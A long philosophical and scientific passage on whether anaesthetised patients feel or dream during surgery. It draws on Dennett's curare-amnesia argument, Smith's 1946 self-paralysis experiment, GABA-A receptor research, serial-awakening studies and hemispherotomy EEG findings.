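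Dennett expects most people to refuse the mixture, even if it were cheaper and safer than a true anaesthetic. A few people told him they would take it untroubled, and he suspects they were influenced by logical behaviourism, which holds that talk about pain is really talk about behaviour. He then asks how anyone knows that the anaesthetics in use are not such a mixture. Anaesthetists do routinely give curare or related drugs, and several of their other drugs impair memory.

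The argument from absent recall can be set out in steps:

1. A patient who received curare and the amnesic would feel the surgery.
2. That patient would lie still and later remember nothing, and so would a patient who felt nothing.
3. Evidence that would look the same either way can't show that a patient felt nothing.
4. Therefore stillness and a lack of memory don't show that a patient felt nothing.

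This is a weak conclusion and it is hard to fault. A much stronger one needs an extra premise:

5. Real anaesthetics act as the mixture would, blocking movement and memory while experience goes on.
6. Therefore patients usually feel their surgery.

Dennett doesn't assert the extra premise, and the first four steps give no reason to believe it. Some simple arithmetic shows why. Let *p* be the probability, before anyone asks the patient, that she felt the surgery, and let *f* be the chance that a patient who felt it would forget it. A patient who felt nothing always reports nothing. Then

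P(felt it | no recall) = *pf* / (*pf* + 1 − *p*).

Suppose *p* starts at 0.5. If the drugs spared memory and only one in ten patients who had an experience forgot it, a report of nothing would cut the probability to about 9%. If the drugs erased the memory in 95% of cases, the same report would cut it only to about 49%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a patient's report of nothing is nearly worthless as evidence after a strong amnesic. It gives no reason to change their mind to anyone who was already almost certain that surgical patients feel nothing, or almost certain that they feel something.

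Dennett adds that the patient's silence would be only a practical obstacle, since electrodes on the nerves that drive her muscles could work a signalling device even while the muscles were paralysed. More simply, anaesthetists can keep the relaxant out of one arm and ask the patient to squeeze a hand. Some patients do so and later remember nothing. Philosophers use "zombie" to mean an imagined being that behaves exactly like a person but feels nothing. A forum post, *Inverse p-zombies*, discusses anaesthesia as the place where the reverse might really occur, a being that feels but shows no sign of it.

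### The doctors who took curare for an anaesthetic

People mistook curare's paralysis for insensibility long before surgeons used the drug. The Wood Library-Museum's *Curare*, a set of reprinted historical papers, includes experiments by the surgeon Benjamin Brodie, who put the poison into wounds in guinea pigs and concluded in 1811 that it acts on the brain. The following year he described a poisoned cat that he had kept alive by inflating its lungs. After forty minutes its pupils still reacted to light, but Brodie recorded that it was "perfectly motionless and insensible". It showed what he took to be the first signs of sensibility after two hours and forty minutes. Brodie could see that the cat was motionless, but he had to infer that it was insensible, because a paralysed cat that felt everything would have looked the same.

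Anaesthetists began giving curare during operations in the following century. The Curious Clinicians' *The Man Who Purposefully Paralyzed Himself* recounts that most gave it alongside an anaesthetic, but some believed that curare sedated patients and used it alone or with only local anaesthesia. According to Dennett, the patients lay quiet during surgery and complained bitterly once the drug wore off that they had been awake and in agony. Their doctors didn't believe them. Dennett thinks this may be because most of the patients were infants and small children.

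The anaesthetist Scott Smith settled the question on 10 January 1946 by having colleagues paralyse him while he was awake. The team published the experiment in 1947. They attached an EEG and agreed on signals: Smith would speak for as long as he could, then use whatever muscles still worked. They began infusing purified curare at 2:11 in the afternoon. By 2:20 he could no longer speak but could nod and twitch his fingers. At 2:26, after a further dose, he could not open his eyes or breathe unaided, but he still felt pain and answered questions correctly. His remaining movements then failed one after another. His colleagues put a tube into his windpipe at 2:45 and gave him a drug to reverse the paralysis at 2:51. In an interview some thirty years later, Smith remembered choking, a feeling of drowning, and panic so strong that he felt almost psychotic.

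Curare had no anaesthetic effect on Smith, and doctors accepted the result. Researchers have since paralysed other awake volunteers. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes one such study, which tested a device for measuring how strongly a relaxant is acting. Until Smith lost his last movements, his colleagues could check that he was conscious by asking him. For the minutes after that, they relied on his EEG and, once he recovered, his memory. If someone had added Dennett's amnesic to the infusion, Smith would have remembered nothing of those minutes, and a colleague who believed that large doses of curare cause unconsciousness could have gone on believing it. The history of curare therefore shows that people can be fully conscious while looking anaesthetised, but researchers needed a subject with an intact memory to discover this.

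### Patients who are awake and do not remember

Doctors have also used the other half of Dennett's mixture, a drug that disrupts memory. They once widely gave women in labour scopolamine, together with morphine or a sedative, to produce what they called "twilight sleep". A woman might cry out during the birth and afterwards remember little or none of it. Scopolamine doesn't relieve pain, though the morphine would have given some relief. Dennett found a standard pharmacology textbook that described twilight sleep as producing "obstetrical amnesia or analgesia", as though the two were much the same.

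He also reports that a prominent anaesthetist told him the team sometimes gave scopolamine "to get us off the hook" when they suspected a patient had been awake during surgery. It didn't always work. This is one man's remark from the 1970s, so it isn't evidence of how common the practice was. But it shows an anaesthetist treating the loss of a memory as a remedy for an experience he thought had probably happened.

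Midazolam is an everyday example. Patients sedated with it for a minor procedure may follow instructions and talk with the doctor, then deny afterwards that they were awake. To hold a conversation, they must remember a sentence long enough to answer it, so the drug evidently spares memory that lasts for seconds and blocks memory that lasts for hours. Their answers are as good a sign of experience as anyone's. When a reader of a philosophy website wrote in about a medical procedure they had undergone, the philosopher William Rapaport (2011) replied by pointing to Dennett's imaginary drug, which he drily called "pleasant". Whether forgotten pain still harms the person who felt it remains an open moral question.

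Real amnesics differ from Dennett's in two ways that affect the argument. First, his drug leaves memory working throughout the operation and destroys the record later, so after an hour of suffering the patient would know how long it had lasted. Midazolam stops new memories from lasting but doesn't remove those formed before it took effect, so a patient who was awake on it might lose track of what had happened a few minutes earlier. That could make the ordeal less bad, or at least less cumulative. Second, midazolam and scopolamine do more than block memory. Midazolam calms and sedates, and scopolamine can cause hallucinations and a kind of euphoria. Patients on these drugs have experiences, but these may differ from what an undrugged person would experience in their place.

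These cases establish the weak conclusion without any thought experiment, because people visibly have experiences and later report none. They don't establish the strong conclusion, because a patient chatting through a colonoscopy is lightly sedated, which is a clearly different state from that of a patient who has had a full dose of propofol and doesn't react to her name.

### How a drug blocks memory

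Lasting memories of events depend on the hippocampus, a structure deep inside each temporal lobe. When one cell there repeatedly helps to make another fire, the synapse between them grows stronger and can stay stronger for hours or longer. Neuroscientists call this long-term potentiation and treat it as the cellular counterpart of storing a memory. In the most-studied pathways, it requires the voltage of the receiving cell to rise far enough to unblock its NMDA receptors. Extra inhibition keeps the voltage down, so the cell's synapses do not strengthen, although it can still receive signals and pass some of them on.

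Some anaesthetics provide this extra inhibition in the hippocampus at low doses because of how GABA-A receptors are built. Each receptor consists of five protein subunits, which come in several types, and the mammalian brain contains about 25 combinations, according to *Changes in Memory, Sedation, and Receptor Kinetics*. Drugs affect some combinations more than others. *Control of contextual memory through interneuronal α5-GABAA receptors* reports that receptors containing the α5 subunit are most concentrated in the hippocampus, with moderate numbers throughout the cortex. Many of them lie outside the synapses, where they respond to low levels of stray GABA and produce steady background inhibition.

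The best evidence that amnesia is a separate effect comes from etomidate, an injected anaesthetic that acts very selectively on GABA-A receptors. Researchers compared normal mice with mice bred without the receptor's α5 subunit. They used a water maze, in which mice learn where a platform is hidden below the surface, and fear conditioning, in which mice learn to freeze when they meet surroundings or a signal they associate with a shock. *Mapping the contribution of β3-containing GABAA receptors* reports that etomidate impaired learning in both tests in the normal mice, but not in those without α5. The drug also reduced long-term potentiation in the hippocampus, but only in the normal mice. Yet it still sedated the mice without α5. Kordas cites this as evidence that amnesia can be separated experimentally from sedation and from hypnosis, the anaesthetists' word for drug-induced unconsciousness.

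A similar effect occurs after the drug has gone. *Targeting γ-aminobutyric acid type A receptors to mitigate perioperative neurocognitive disorders* describes rodent studies in which etomidate caused hippocampal cells to put more α5 receptors on their surfaces, which increased background inhibition for up to a week. A sedative dose of 8 milligrams per kilogram impaired recognition of familiar objects for up to 72 hours. By then the animals had long since cleared the drug and were awake and active, but their memory was still poor. The argument from absent recall depends on this combination of wakefulness and poor memory.

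Different drugs evidently block memory by different routes, not all of which depend on α5. Midazolam is a benzodiazepine, a class of drugs that bind to a different site on the receptor from etomidate. *Benzodiazepine-induced anterograde amnesia* reports that removing α5 did not prevent the amnesia these drugs cause. The review describes the α1 subunit as more likely to mediate it and the role of α5 as ambiguous. Isoflurane's amnesia also seems to involve α1. Propofol blocked memory as usual in mice with a mutation in another subunit, β3, so that effect must depend on other receptors. The etomidate experiment still shows that a drug's amnesic effect can be distinct from its sedative one, but it doesn't show that the two separate in the same way for propofol, which most surgical patients receive.

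### What the drugs do besides blocking memory

The mice without α5 also count against the strong conclusion. If etomidate blocked only memory and movement, removing its effect on memory should leave the mice alert but unable to move well. Instead, they were sedated, and larger doses still anaesthetised them. Etomidate therefore has some effect other than amnesia and its consequences.

A defender of the strong conclusion can answer that experimenters judge hypnosis in a mouse by a movement, whether it rolls back onto its feet, so the effect that survived the loss of α5 may have been only a kind of paralysis. The mouse data can't exclude this, so we need reports from people. People given a small dose of a sedative usually describe drowsiness, drifting attention and a world that seems further off. Nobody describes being wide awake but unable to move, as Smith did after curare. Sedatives therefore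 change experience itself, at least at doses where people can still talk.

Anaesthetics block memory at lower doses than they remove consciousness, which is also evidence against this view. *Structural basis for activation and potentiation in a human α5β3 GABAA receptor* attributes the amnesia that etomidate causes at low doses to the α5 receptors. In the rodent work, the anaesthetising dose was 20 milligrams per kilogram, two and a half times the sedative dose that already impaired memory. Surgical doses are thus well above what amnesia requires, and the extra drug slows and fragments activity across the cortex, which a drug that only blocked memory would not be expected to do.

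A surgical dose of such a drug is far more than enough to stop a patient remembering the operation, so her later report is least informative at the doses where the anaesthetist most needs it. The case against the strong conclusion therefore has to rest on what the drugs do to the brain and to people who can still speak, rather than on the millions of patients who woke up content.

Dennett considered whether the anaesthetic itself might paralyse people, so that even those given no muscle relaxant lie awake. He cites experiments in which researchers stimulated the motor nerves of deeply anaesthetised people and the muscles twitched, so the drugs had not blocked signals from nerve to muscle as curare does. Anaesthetic vapours do suppress movement by acting on the spinal cord, and in principle this could leave a person motionless but awake. But they also act on the cortex and thalamus, and there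 is no evidence that their action there leaves experience intact.

Dennett himself concludes that general anaesthetics "are not misnamed". According to the physiology of the 1970s, they work by damping the reticular formation, a network in the brainstem that keeps the cortex aroused. Signals from the scalpel still reach the cortex but don't spread as they usually would, so the brain never completes the analysis that would turn them into a perceived pain. Researchers now put more weight on the cortex and thalamus, but the idea that signals arrive and fail to spread has held up well. Dennett argues that it isn't enough to say that the drugs make people unconscious and that unconscious people can't feel pain, because without an account of what unconsciousness is, nobody can tell it apart from a strange form of paralysis.

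He was less reassuring about how anaesthetists used the drugs. He granted that at the deepest levels almost nothing is left that could be in pain, but anaesthetists avoid those levels. He saw them moving towards lighter anaesthesia, with relaxants, painkillers, sedatives and amnesics to deal with whatever the light anaesthetic failed to control. He quoted a 1969 textbook's account of halothane, a vapour then in common use. It relaxed muscles incompletely and relieved pain poorly, so doctors supplemented it with nitrous oxide and a relaxant.

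The view that anaesthesia blocks only memory and movement fails as a general account of what the drugs do, but it could be true of a particular patient for a few minutes. Relaxants and hypnotics wear off independently. If a propofol line comes loose, or a frail patient gets a cautious dose and the surgeon then makes a large incision, the paralysis may outlast the unconsciousness while enough drug remains to prevent a memory. The patient would be close to Dennett's case, except that she would usually also have an opioid in her blood. She might be awake and frightened but feel little pain, or feel pressure and tugging without minding it.

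The neurophysiologist Mary Brazier once suggested that anaesthetics might disrupt memory so badly that a person forgets each moment as it passes. Such a person could never finish recognising a sensation as pain and, according to the theory, a pain that nobody recognises is no pain at all. The idea has some appeal, because hearing a word or feeling a blow takes time, and a brain that retained nothing for even a fraction of a second might have no experience to forget. If Brazier was right, this extreme amnesia would itself abolish experience, so her proposal does not support the claim that surgical patients suffer and forget. The amnesia that α5 receptors produce is much milder, as is that of midazolam patients, who can follow a conversation.

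### Whether there is always a fact of the matter

So far we have assumed that a patient either felt pain during the operation or didn't. Dennett doubts that this is always true. His main example is morphine. People who receive it when they are already in pain often report that the pain is as intense as before but that they no longer mind it. Patients who have had a lobotomy, an operation that cuts connections in the frontal lobes, sometimes report the same.

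Most people believe that nobody can be wrong about being in pain, and that pain is by its nature awful. The morphine patients say they are in pain that isn't awful, so at least one of these beliefs seems to be false. We could keep both by saying that the patients don't really believe what they sincerely say, but then nobody could be sure of their own beliefs. Dennett infers that the ordinary concept of pain is incoherent, so no theory could fit everything people believe about pain.

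He recommends dropping the idea that pain has any essential features. Scientists should look for whatever brain states normally produce the normal effects of pain, and call those states pain. If they ever find them, they will be able to say whether general anaesthetics prevent pain "or have some other equally acceptable effect". These would be real discoveries, but they would depend on a somewhat arbitrary decision about what counts as pain. If a half-anaesthetised patient had some of the usual effects of pain but not others, there might be no answer to whether the patient was in pain until someone had made that decision.

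This is persuasive about borderline states, and anaesthesia probably produces many of them. A patient whose heart races at the incision, whose cortex registers the cut faintly and who has no urge to escape may be in a condition that the word "pain" was never meant to cover. But Dennett's own thought experiment depends on a clear case. The patient given curare and an amnesic has every normal effect of pain except movement, and he says outright that she would know during the operation. Smith did not need a decision about terminology to know that he was suffering as he struggled for breath at 2:45. An amnesic given an hour later would have erased his memory of the suffering without changing the fact that he had suffered.

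Doubts about the word "pain" also don't automatically extend to experience in general. Someone can be unsure whether to call a sensation a pain, an ache or a pressure and still be sure that there is a sensation. Anyone who thinks consciousness fades by degrees should expect that, at some moments as a patient drifts off after the injection, there is no definite answer to whether the patient is experiencing anything. But such moments are a poor reason to think there is no answer for an hour of surgery, during which the patient might have felt a great deal or nothing.

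## The view that experience continues but is cut off from the world

Someone who dreams through an operation is conscious but feels nothing of the surgery. Sanders, Tononi, Laureys and Sleigh drew attention to this state in 2012 by distinguishing consciousness from connectedness, and a group at the University of Turku in Finland has since gathered much of the evidence that it is common. A dreaming patient doesn't respond to a command because she doesn't hear it, and she may forget the dream as quickly as people forget their dreams in the morning.

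Hardly anyone disputes that experience can continue, cut off from the world, under ketamine, and Chauhan and Khan classify the detachment it causes as a form of disconnected consciousness. The disagreement is mostly about how often people dream under propofol, dexmedetomidine and the vapours. There is good evidence that some unresponsive people dream on these drugs. The claim that most surgical patients have experiences for much of their operation is much bolder, and the best evidence for it comes from volunteers who did not have surgery.

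### Waking people while the drug is still flowing

A patient who describes a dream in the recovery room is relying on a memory that the drugs have been impairing for hours. Radek, Kallionpää and colleagues (2018), in *Dreaming and awareness during dexmedetomidine- and propofol-induced unresponsiveness*, shortened the delay between experience and report by interviewing people during the infusion. They gave 23 healthy volunteers dexmedetomidine and 24 propofol, raised the dose in steps until each person stopped responding, then roused them and asked what they had experienced. The volunteers reported experiences after 90% of awakenings from dexmedetomidine and 74% from propofol. A study that repeats this method on the same person is called a serial-awakening study.

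The Turku group later compared anaesthesia with natural sleep in the same people. For *Subjective experiences during dexmedetomidine- or propofol-induced unresponsiveness and non-rapid eye movement sleep*, Katja Valli and colleagues tested 39 young men. The men heard ten sentences and squeezed one handle if the last word made sense and another if it didn't. A man who answered none of them counted as unresponsive. After scanning his brain, the researchers called his name, nudged his shoulder and asked whether he had dreamed. They then scanned him again and interviewed him in full about seven and a half minutes after the first question. If he became unresponsive again at the same dose, they repeated the procedure. Finally, they raised the dose by half, and this time stopped the drug before the interview.

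In 53 of the 76 interviews (70%), the men described a specific experience from the unresponsive period. In another seven, the man felt sure that he had experienced something but couldn't say what. About 18 weeks later, the team kept 37 of the men awake for 30 hours, let them fall asleep in the scanner and woke them from non-REM sleep. The men described specific experiences in 47 of these 73 interviews (64%), which is not significantly different from the earlier 70%.

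Bajwa, Nilsen and colleagues (2025), in *A repeated awakening study exploring the capacity of complexity measures*, sedated their 20 volunteers more deeply, adjusting each person's propofol until only strong stimulation would rouse them. They then woke the volunteers, with the propofol still running, by shouting their name and squeezing the muscle between neck and shoulder. They asked "What did you experience?" and then "Did you experience anything?", and combined the two answers into one verdict. One volunteer reported having belonged to a wolf pack. Another described a dog and an exciting chase, though some of the words were unintelligible.

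The researchers tried to wake volunteers 52 times. They judged that 24 attempts gave evidence of experience, 5 gave evidence of none and 23 gave no usable answer, because the volunteer didn't wake up, said nothing or couldn't be understood. They report that 82% of interpretable responses (24 of 29) described an experience. The true rate across all 52 attempts could be anywhere from 46%, if there was no experience in any of the 23 unusable cases, to 90%, if there was experience in all of them. The 82% figure is right only if experience was about as common in the unusable cases as in the others. That is doubtful, since failing to wake up or speak may be a sign of deeper sedation.

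Other studies have the same problem to varying degrees. In a larger Turku experiment, reported in *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia*, Oskari Kantonen and colleagues interviewed each volunteer once, just after stopping the drug. The table shows experiences as a share of usable interviews, then as a share of all the unresponsive periods the researchers might have asked about.

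| Study | Drug | Unresponsive periods | Usable interviews | Experience reported | Share of interviews | Share of all periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valli and colleagues | Dexmedetomidine | 51 | 46 | 31 | 67% | 61% |
| Valli and colleagues | Propofol | 36 | 30 | 22 | 73% | 61% |
| Bajwa and colleagues | Propofol | 52 | 29 | 24 | 83% | 46% |
| Kantonen and colleagues | Dexmedetomidine | 20 | 18 | 15 | 83% | 75% |
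| Kantonen and colleagues | Propofol | 15 | 11 | 4 | 36% | 27% |
| Kantonen and colleagues | Sevoflurane | 30 | 11 | 5 | 45% | 17% |

If the reports are genuine, the figures in the last column are minimums. They are well above zero for every drug, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that unresponsive people are unconscious. The figure for sevoflurane has the weakest support, because nearly two thirds of the unresponsive volunteers who received it gave no interview.

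### Dreams, memories of the room and awareness of it

Valli and colleagues sorted the content of their 53 reports of experience into three kinds, and a single report could contain more than one. Thirty-three reports included dreaming, which was imagery unrelated to the laboratory. That is 43% of all 76 interviews, well below the headline figure of 70%. Forty-seven included memory incorporation, which was content about the room, the staff or the procedure that the man could have picked up before he became unresponsive. Only three included awareness, which was content about an event that happened while he was unresponsive and that he couldn't have expected.

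These kinds of experience were often mixed. One man was lying in the scanner and experienced his girlfriend sitting beside him on the scanner bed, discussing their holiday plans, though she wasn't there. Another man recalled people moving chairs in the next room and someone touching his arm. His report alone can't show whether he was hearing and feeling these things at the time, and so was connected to the world, or was remembering them from before the drug took hold, and so was disconnected. The Turku researchers suspect that connection to the world is a matter of degree, with a grey zone in which perception, memory and imagination mix.

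During surgery, a patient who is only partly disconnected might dream about the operation while perceiving some of it. Some anaesthetists use the term "near-miss awareness" when a dream includes sounds or sensations from the operating theatre. Disconnection protects a patient from feeling the surgery only if it is fairly complete. The volunteers' experience doesn't test this, because they were exposed only to a scanner and recorded sentences, which are much easier to sleep through than an incision.

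### Why volunteers report more dreams than patients

Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, reviewed 157 studies published between 1921 and 2024, with nearly 88,000 participants. In large clinical trials, typically 3% to 8% of patients recalled a dream, whereas in experiments with volunteers the rate was often 40% to 80%. The reviewers think the rate is lower in patients mostly because they forget their dreams, rather than because they have fewer of them.

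Hospital conditions make forgetting likely. A surgical patient usually receives several drugs, often including an opioid and sometimes midazolam, and wakes to pain, noise and people giving instructions. The interview may come hours or days later. A volunteer usually receives one drug, wakes in a controlled setting and is interviewed at once, knowing from the consent form that someone will ask about dreams. Surgical patients also report more dreams when interviewed promptly. Valli and colleagues cite studies in which 22% to 28% of patients reported dreaming when interviewed immediately after general anaesthesia without ketamine.

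Other findings in the review suggest that memory is involved. People who often remember their dreams at home are more likely to report a dream after anaesthesia. One study found fewer dream reports after scopolamine, the "twilight sleep" drug, than after a related drug, atropine. Another found more dream reports after flumazenil, which reverses benzodiazepines such as midazolam. Several studies found fewer dream reports in patients given benzodiazepines, but more studies found no difference.

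Suppose a trial records dreams in 5% of surgical patients. Half of all patients may have dreamed, with nine out of ten dreamers forgetting before anyone asked. That is quite possible with amnesic drugs and a delayed interview. But the trial would also record 5% if only one patient in ten dreamed and half of those forgot. The gap between trials and experiments shows that a clinical interview is a poor way to count dreams, but it is much weaker evidence of how many there were. The experimental rates also come from only 356 different people across 16 volunteer studies, several of which share data.

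The dreams patients remember are mostly pleasant. Patients describe family, friends, holidays and the beach, and sometimes the hospital, usually without distress. Dreams on propofol and dexmedetomidine tend to be short, simple and static, like those of non-REM sleep, though Valli's volunteers described more movement and change in their dreams under the drugs than in their dreams during sleep. Ketamine dreams are stranger, with floating, distorted bodies, unearthly places and sometimes death. Every adult clinical study with a recall rate of 65% or more used ketamine or a related drug.

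Sikka and colleagues conclude that dream recall is not associated with awareness during surgery, although one of the studies they list did find a link. Some doctors used to treat a reported dream as a warning that the anaesthetic had been too light. However, four studies found more dreaming in patients whose EEG monitors had indicated deeper anaesthesia, and seven found no relationship between dreaming and depth. If dreams came only from patients who were nearly awake throughout the operation, dreaming should have been more common under lighter anaesthesia.

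### Brain activity that marks disconnection

Researchers who only compare unresponsive people with awake ones can't distinguish the effects of losing experience from the effects of losing contact with the world. They can separate the two by keeping the drug level constant and grouping the brain recordings by what people report experiencing.

In 2022, Casey and colleagues used 256 scalp electrodes to compare disconnected experience with no reported experience. According to Sikka and colleagues, the team repeatedly woke volunteers from dexmedetomidine sedation and analysed the last 20 seconds of EEG before each awakening, then checked the patterns in people on propofol and in natural sleep. When people reported a disconnected experience, slow waves had been stronger towards the front of the brain's midline than when people were aware of their surroundings, and fast activity had been weaker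 in parts of the temporal and frontal cortex. When people reported no experience, the ratio of fast to slow activity had been lower still, mainly in the cingulate cortex, which runs along the midline. The EEG changes linked to disconnection and to reports of no experience were therefore in partly different places.

In 2024 the same team used these recordings to test ten EEG measures that other researchers had proposed as markers of consciousness. Most of them also tracked connectedness. The flow of information from the front of the cortex to the back, estimated with a form of transfer entropy, fell when people became disconnected, but it didn't differ between people who had been dreaming and people who reported nothing. Work on ketamine had already suggested that losing this feedback might disconnect people without ending their experience, and Casey's results suggest the same for dexmedetomidine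 and propofol.

Two other measures, the spectral exponent and permutation entropy, were better at separating dreamers from people with nothing to report. The spectral exponent describes how steeply the EEG's power falls from slow frequencies to fast ones, and permutation entropy measures how unpredictable the signal's rises and falls are. But Kordas points out that none of the resting EEG measures in this work was specific to experience.

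Sounds gave a more puzzling result. A waking brain responds less and less to a repeated tone, then reacts strongly when the tone changes. In volunteers disconnected by dexmedetomidine, Casey's team found similar responses to repeated and changed tones, as though each one were unexpected. A model fitted to these responses implied that feedback between the frontal and auditory regions had mostly increased for the repeated tones, whereas the transfer-entropy analysis suggested that feedback had decreased. The two methods measure different things, but disconnection is evidently more complicated than a loss of feedback.

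Measurements of brain metabolism suggest a role for the thalamus. Kantonen and colleagues gave 140 young men a fixed concentration of propofol, dexmedetomidine, sevoflurane or S-ketamine, a more potent form of ketamine, and gave another 20 saline. They chose each concentration so that about half of the men would stop responding, which let them compare responsive and unresponsive men who had roughly the same amount of drug in them. They also injected a radioactive sugar that active brain cells absorb and trap, so a scan taken after the men woke up showed which regions had been active during the infusion.

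With propofol, dexmedetomidine and sevoflurane, the thalamus was less active in the men who had stopped responding, most clearly in a small group of cells near its centre. The drugs also suppressed large areas of the parietal and occipital cortex even in men who were still following commands, so widespread suppression of the cortex isn't enough to disconnect a person. An earlier Turku study, *Foundations of Human Consciousness* (2021), reached a compatible result by waking volunteers at a steady dose. The thalamus, the cingulate cortex and a region of the parietal lobe called the angular gyrus became more active as people regained contact with the room.

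With S-ketamine, unlike the other three drugs, the thalamus was about as active in unresponsive men as in responsive ones, and a small parietal region was, if anything, more active. This agrees with the other evidence that ketamine disconnects people by a different route, but only seven men became reliably unresponsive on it, and none of them could be interviewed straight afterwards. The team also counted unresponsive men as disconnected whether or not they had dreamed, and 16 of the 40 they managed to interview reported no disconnected experience. Low thalamic activity on the other three drugs may therefore be a sign only of disconnection, not of whether the men were having experiences.

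Cecconi, Montupil and colleagues (2024), in *Cerebral characterization of sensory gating in disconnected dreaming states during propofol anesthesia*, object that studies like these compare disconnected people who can't respond with connected people who can, so the difference could reflect arousal or the ability to act, not just disconnection. They have designed an experiment to avoid this problem. They play tones to lightly sedated volunteers in a scanner, then rouse them and ask whether they were dreaming and whether they heard the tones. This lets them compare dreamers who heard the tones with dreamers who didn't, all of them unresponsive at the time. If the thalamus blocks the signals, the auditory cortex should respond less in the dreamers who heard nothing. If the block lies within the cortex, the signals should reach the first auditory area normally but not spread beyond it.

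A marker found by comparing one drug with another is less convincing. Darracq, Funk and colleagues (2018), in *Evoked Alpha Power is Reduced in Disconnected Consciousness During Sleep and Anesthesia*, stimulated the cortex with magnetic pulses and found that the alpha rhythm in its response was weaker on ketamine and in REM sleep than in waking. They took this as a sign of disconnection, and took the weakening of a faster rhythm on propofol and in non-REM sleep as a sign of unconsciousness. But they classed the eight people on propofol as unconscious because none recalled anything after recovery, and the serial-awakening studies give good reason to distrust that inference. Their result for sleep is stronger because they could confirm it by comparing awakenings from non-REM sleep with and without dreams.

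### When the dreams happen

A patient who reports a dream after surgery may have been unconscious for the whole operation and dreamed only as the drug wore off. Several findings in the review by Sikka and colleagues fit this. Eleven of the twelve adult studies that examined the length of the anaesthetic found that it made no difference to dream recall. If patients dreamed throughout and remembered a fair sample of their dreams, longer operations should lead to more reports of dreams. In a 2009 study of sedated patients, those who reported dreams had more fast EEG activity than the others in the last minutes before they woke.

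The reviewers also describe their own attempt to encourage dreaming. They primed patients to expect a dream, used the EEG to guide a gentle emergence from propofol, minimised disturbance and immediately asked about dreams. The recall rate was 93%. They conclude that anaesthetists can safely bring about dreams, which is probably right. But the recall rate can't show when the dreams began, because an undisturbed emergence might preserve a dream from the operation or create the conditions for a new one.

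The serial-awakening studies partly answer this objection. Bajwa and colleagues kept the propofol flowing while they woke people, so the drug wearing off can't explain the dreams people reported. The same is true of the first two rounds of interviews in Valli's study. Before the third round, which followed a 50% increase in dose, the researchers stopped the infusion, and the full interview typically came about 15 minutes later for propofol and 32 for dexmedetomidine. The men in that round reported experiences 71% of the time, but the dreams could have started during recovery. Even at a steady dose, a hard squeeze of the shoulder rouses the brain before the person speaks, and an image or two might form in that interval, though a story about being chased is harder to fit in.

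The reports may also be unreliable. People woken from propofol are confused and often talkative, and someone who thinks the researcher wants a dream may supply one. Bajwa and colleagues repeatedly told their volunteers that a report of nothing was just as interesting. They also asked them to repeat five words and to name the country of each city on a list that included invented cities. The volunteers could repeat the words and rarely made up a country, so they weren't just saying whatever came to mind. This makes the reports of those who could take the test more credible, though inventing a dream may be easier than inventing a city's location.

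Valli's study gives more cause for concern because the men answered twice, and their answers didn't always seem to match. In five cases, a man who had immediately said he'd dreamed could recall no content in the full interview. In nine, a man who had been unsure later described a dream. In fifteen, a man who had said no later reported an experience that included the laboratory. The men in the first five cases probably forgot their dreams. In the other cases, they may have needed time to remember, or may have described a daydream they had during the scan between the two conversations. Both answers may also have been correct in some of the fifteen cases, since most people wouldn't call a vague impression of the scanner room a dream.

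Something like hypnotic suggestion may also affect these reports. In three studies, patients were more likely to report dreams if staff had encouraged them to imagine a favourite place before the injection. The suggestion could have shaped a real dream, as thoughts before bedtime can, or only what groggy patients said when asked.

Dose is a more serious obstacle to applying these results to surgery. The sevoflurane volunteers breathed 0.9%, which is under 0.5 MAC. Valli's team could rouse only the men with less drug in their blood. In the first round, the median propofol concentration was 1.2 micrograms per millilitre in the men they roused and 2.1 in those they couldn't, so the interviews came from the lighter end of an already light range. Darracq's team used data from researchers who also aimed for deeper propofol sedation, in which people didn't react to mild shaking. Nobody described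 an experience after this deeper sedation.

Within the range that researchers have tested, though, higher doses didn't mean fewer dreams. Recall in Valli's study was unrelated to the concentration of either drug. Among the propofol volunteers who reported some content, those who had dreamed had more propofol in their blood than those who recalled only the laboratory. The numbers are small, but they suggest that extra propofol at first deepens the disconnection without reducing dreaming. Experience presumably stops at some higher dose, but these studies can't show which, because they require people to wake up and talk.

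It is hard to tell whether dreams occur during surgical anaesthesia or only as people emerge from it. At surgical doses, a researcher would have to reduce the drug before the volunteer could speak, so any report would follow several minutes of emergence. Sikka and colleagues recommend combining serial awakenings with continuous EEG, using the drug mixtures that surgical patients receive and varying how fast people emerge. If dreams arise only during emergence, a quick awakening should leave less time for them and produce fewer reports. If they occur during the maintenance phase, a quick awakening should produce more reports, since people would have less time to forget. A reliable EEG marker of dreaming would help even more, because researchers could look for it during an operation. They would first have to show that a marker learned from lightly sedated people also indicates dreaming in deeply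 anaesthetised ones.

### Cortex that surgeons have cut off from the world

Hemispherotomy treats severe epilepsy in children by permanently cutting the connections between a diseased hemisphere, or a large part of one, and the rest of the brain. The surgeon leaves the disconnected tissue in place with its blood supply, but it can't control any muscles and receives no signals from the senses, except smell in some cases. After surgery, the child is awake and can talk, using the other hemisphere. Some philosophers and neuroscientists have wondered whether the isolated cortex could be an "island of awareness" with its own experiences, perhaps dreams.

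Two brain-scanning studies found that activity in regions of the isolated hemisphere still fluctuated together in the usual networks. One team took this as a sign of diminished consciousness, and the other raised the possibility that the hemisphere was an island of awareness. But these networks also persist in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, so they are weak evidence of whether the hemisphere has experiences.

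Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, looked at the tissue's electrical activity instead. They compared waking EEGs from ten children before and after surgery that isolated a whole hemisphere in seven of them and the back part of one in the other three. After the operation, large slow waves of less than two cycles per second dominated the isolated cortex. The team also calculated the spectral exponent and compared it with values from 44 other children, awake and asleep. On this measure, the isolated cortex fell between the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, while the connected cortex on the other side stayed close to waking values. The postoperative recordings were made between six months and three years after surgery, so the sleep-like state seems to last.

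The team provisionally infers that awareness in the isolated cortex is absent or reduced. This counts against the idea that healthy-looking cortical networks will go on dreaming when they are cut off. It is much weaker evidence against dreaming under anaesthesia, because hemispherotomy deprives the cortex not only of sensory input but also of the signals from the thalamus and brainstem that keep it aroused. The researchers think the loss of these arousing signals causes the slow waves, since the other hemisphere also lost the connections between the two and didn't slow significantly. A sleeping dreamer keeps the arousing signals. An emulation would keep them too if its operator disconnected the simulated eyes, ears and muscles but left the simulated brainstem and thalamus running, so its position would be closer to the dreamer's.

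Research on sleep supports this distinction. Large, steep, isolated slow waves, which seem to depend on input from the brainstem and thalamus, tend to accompany dream reports. Smaller, more frequent waves that arise within the cortex tend to precede reports of no experience. The waves in the isolated cortex look more like the second type, but the children wore only 19 electrodes, too few to be sure.

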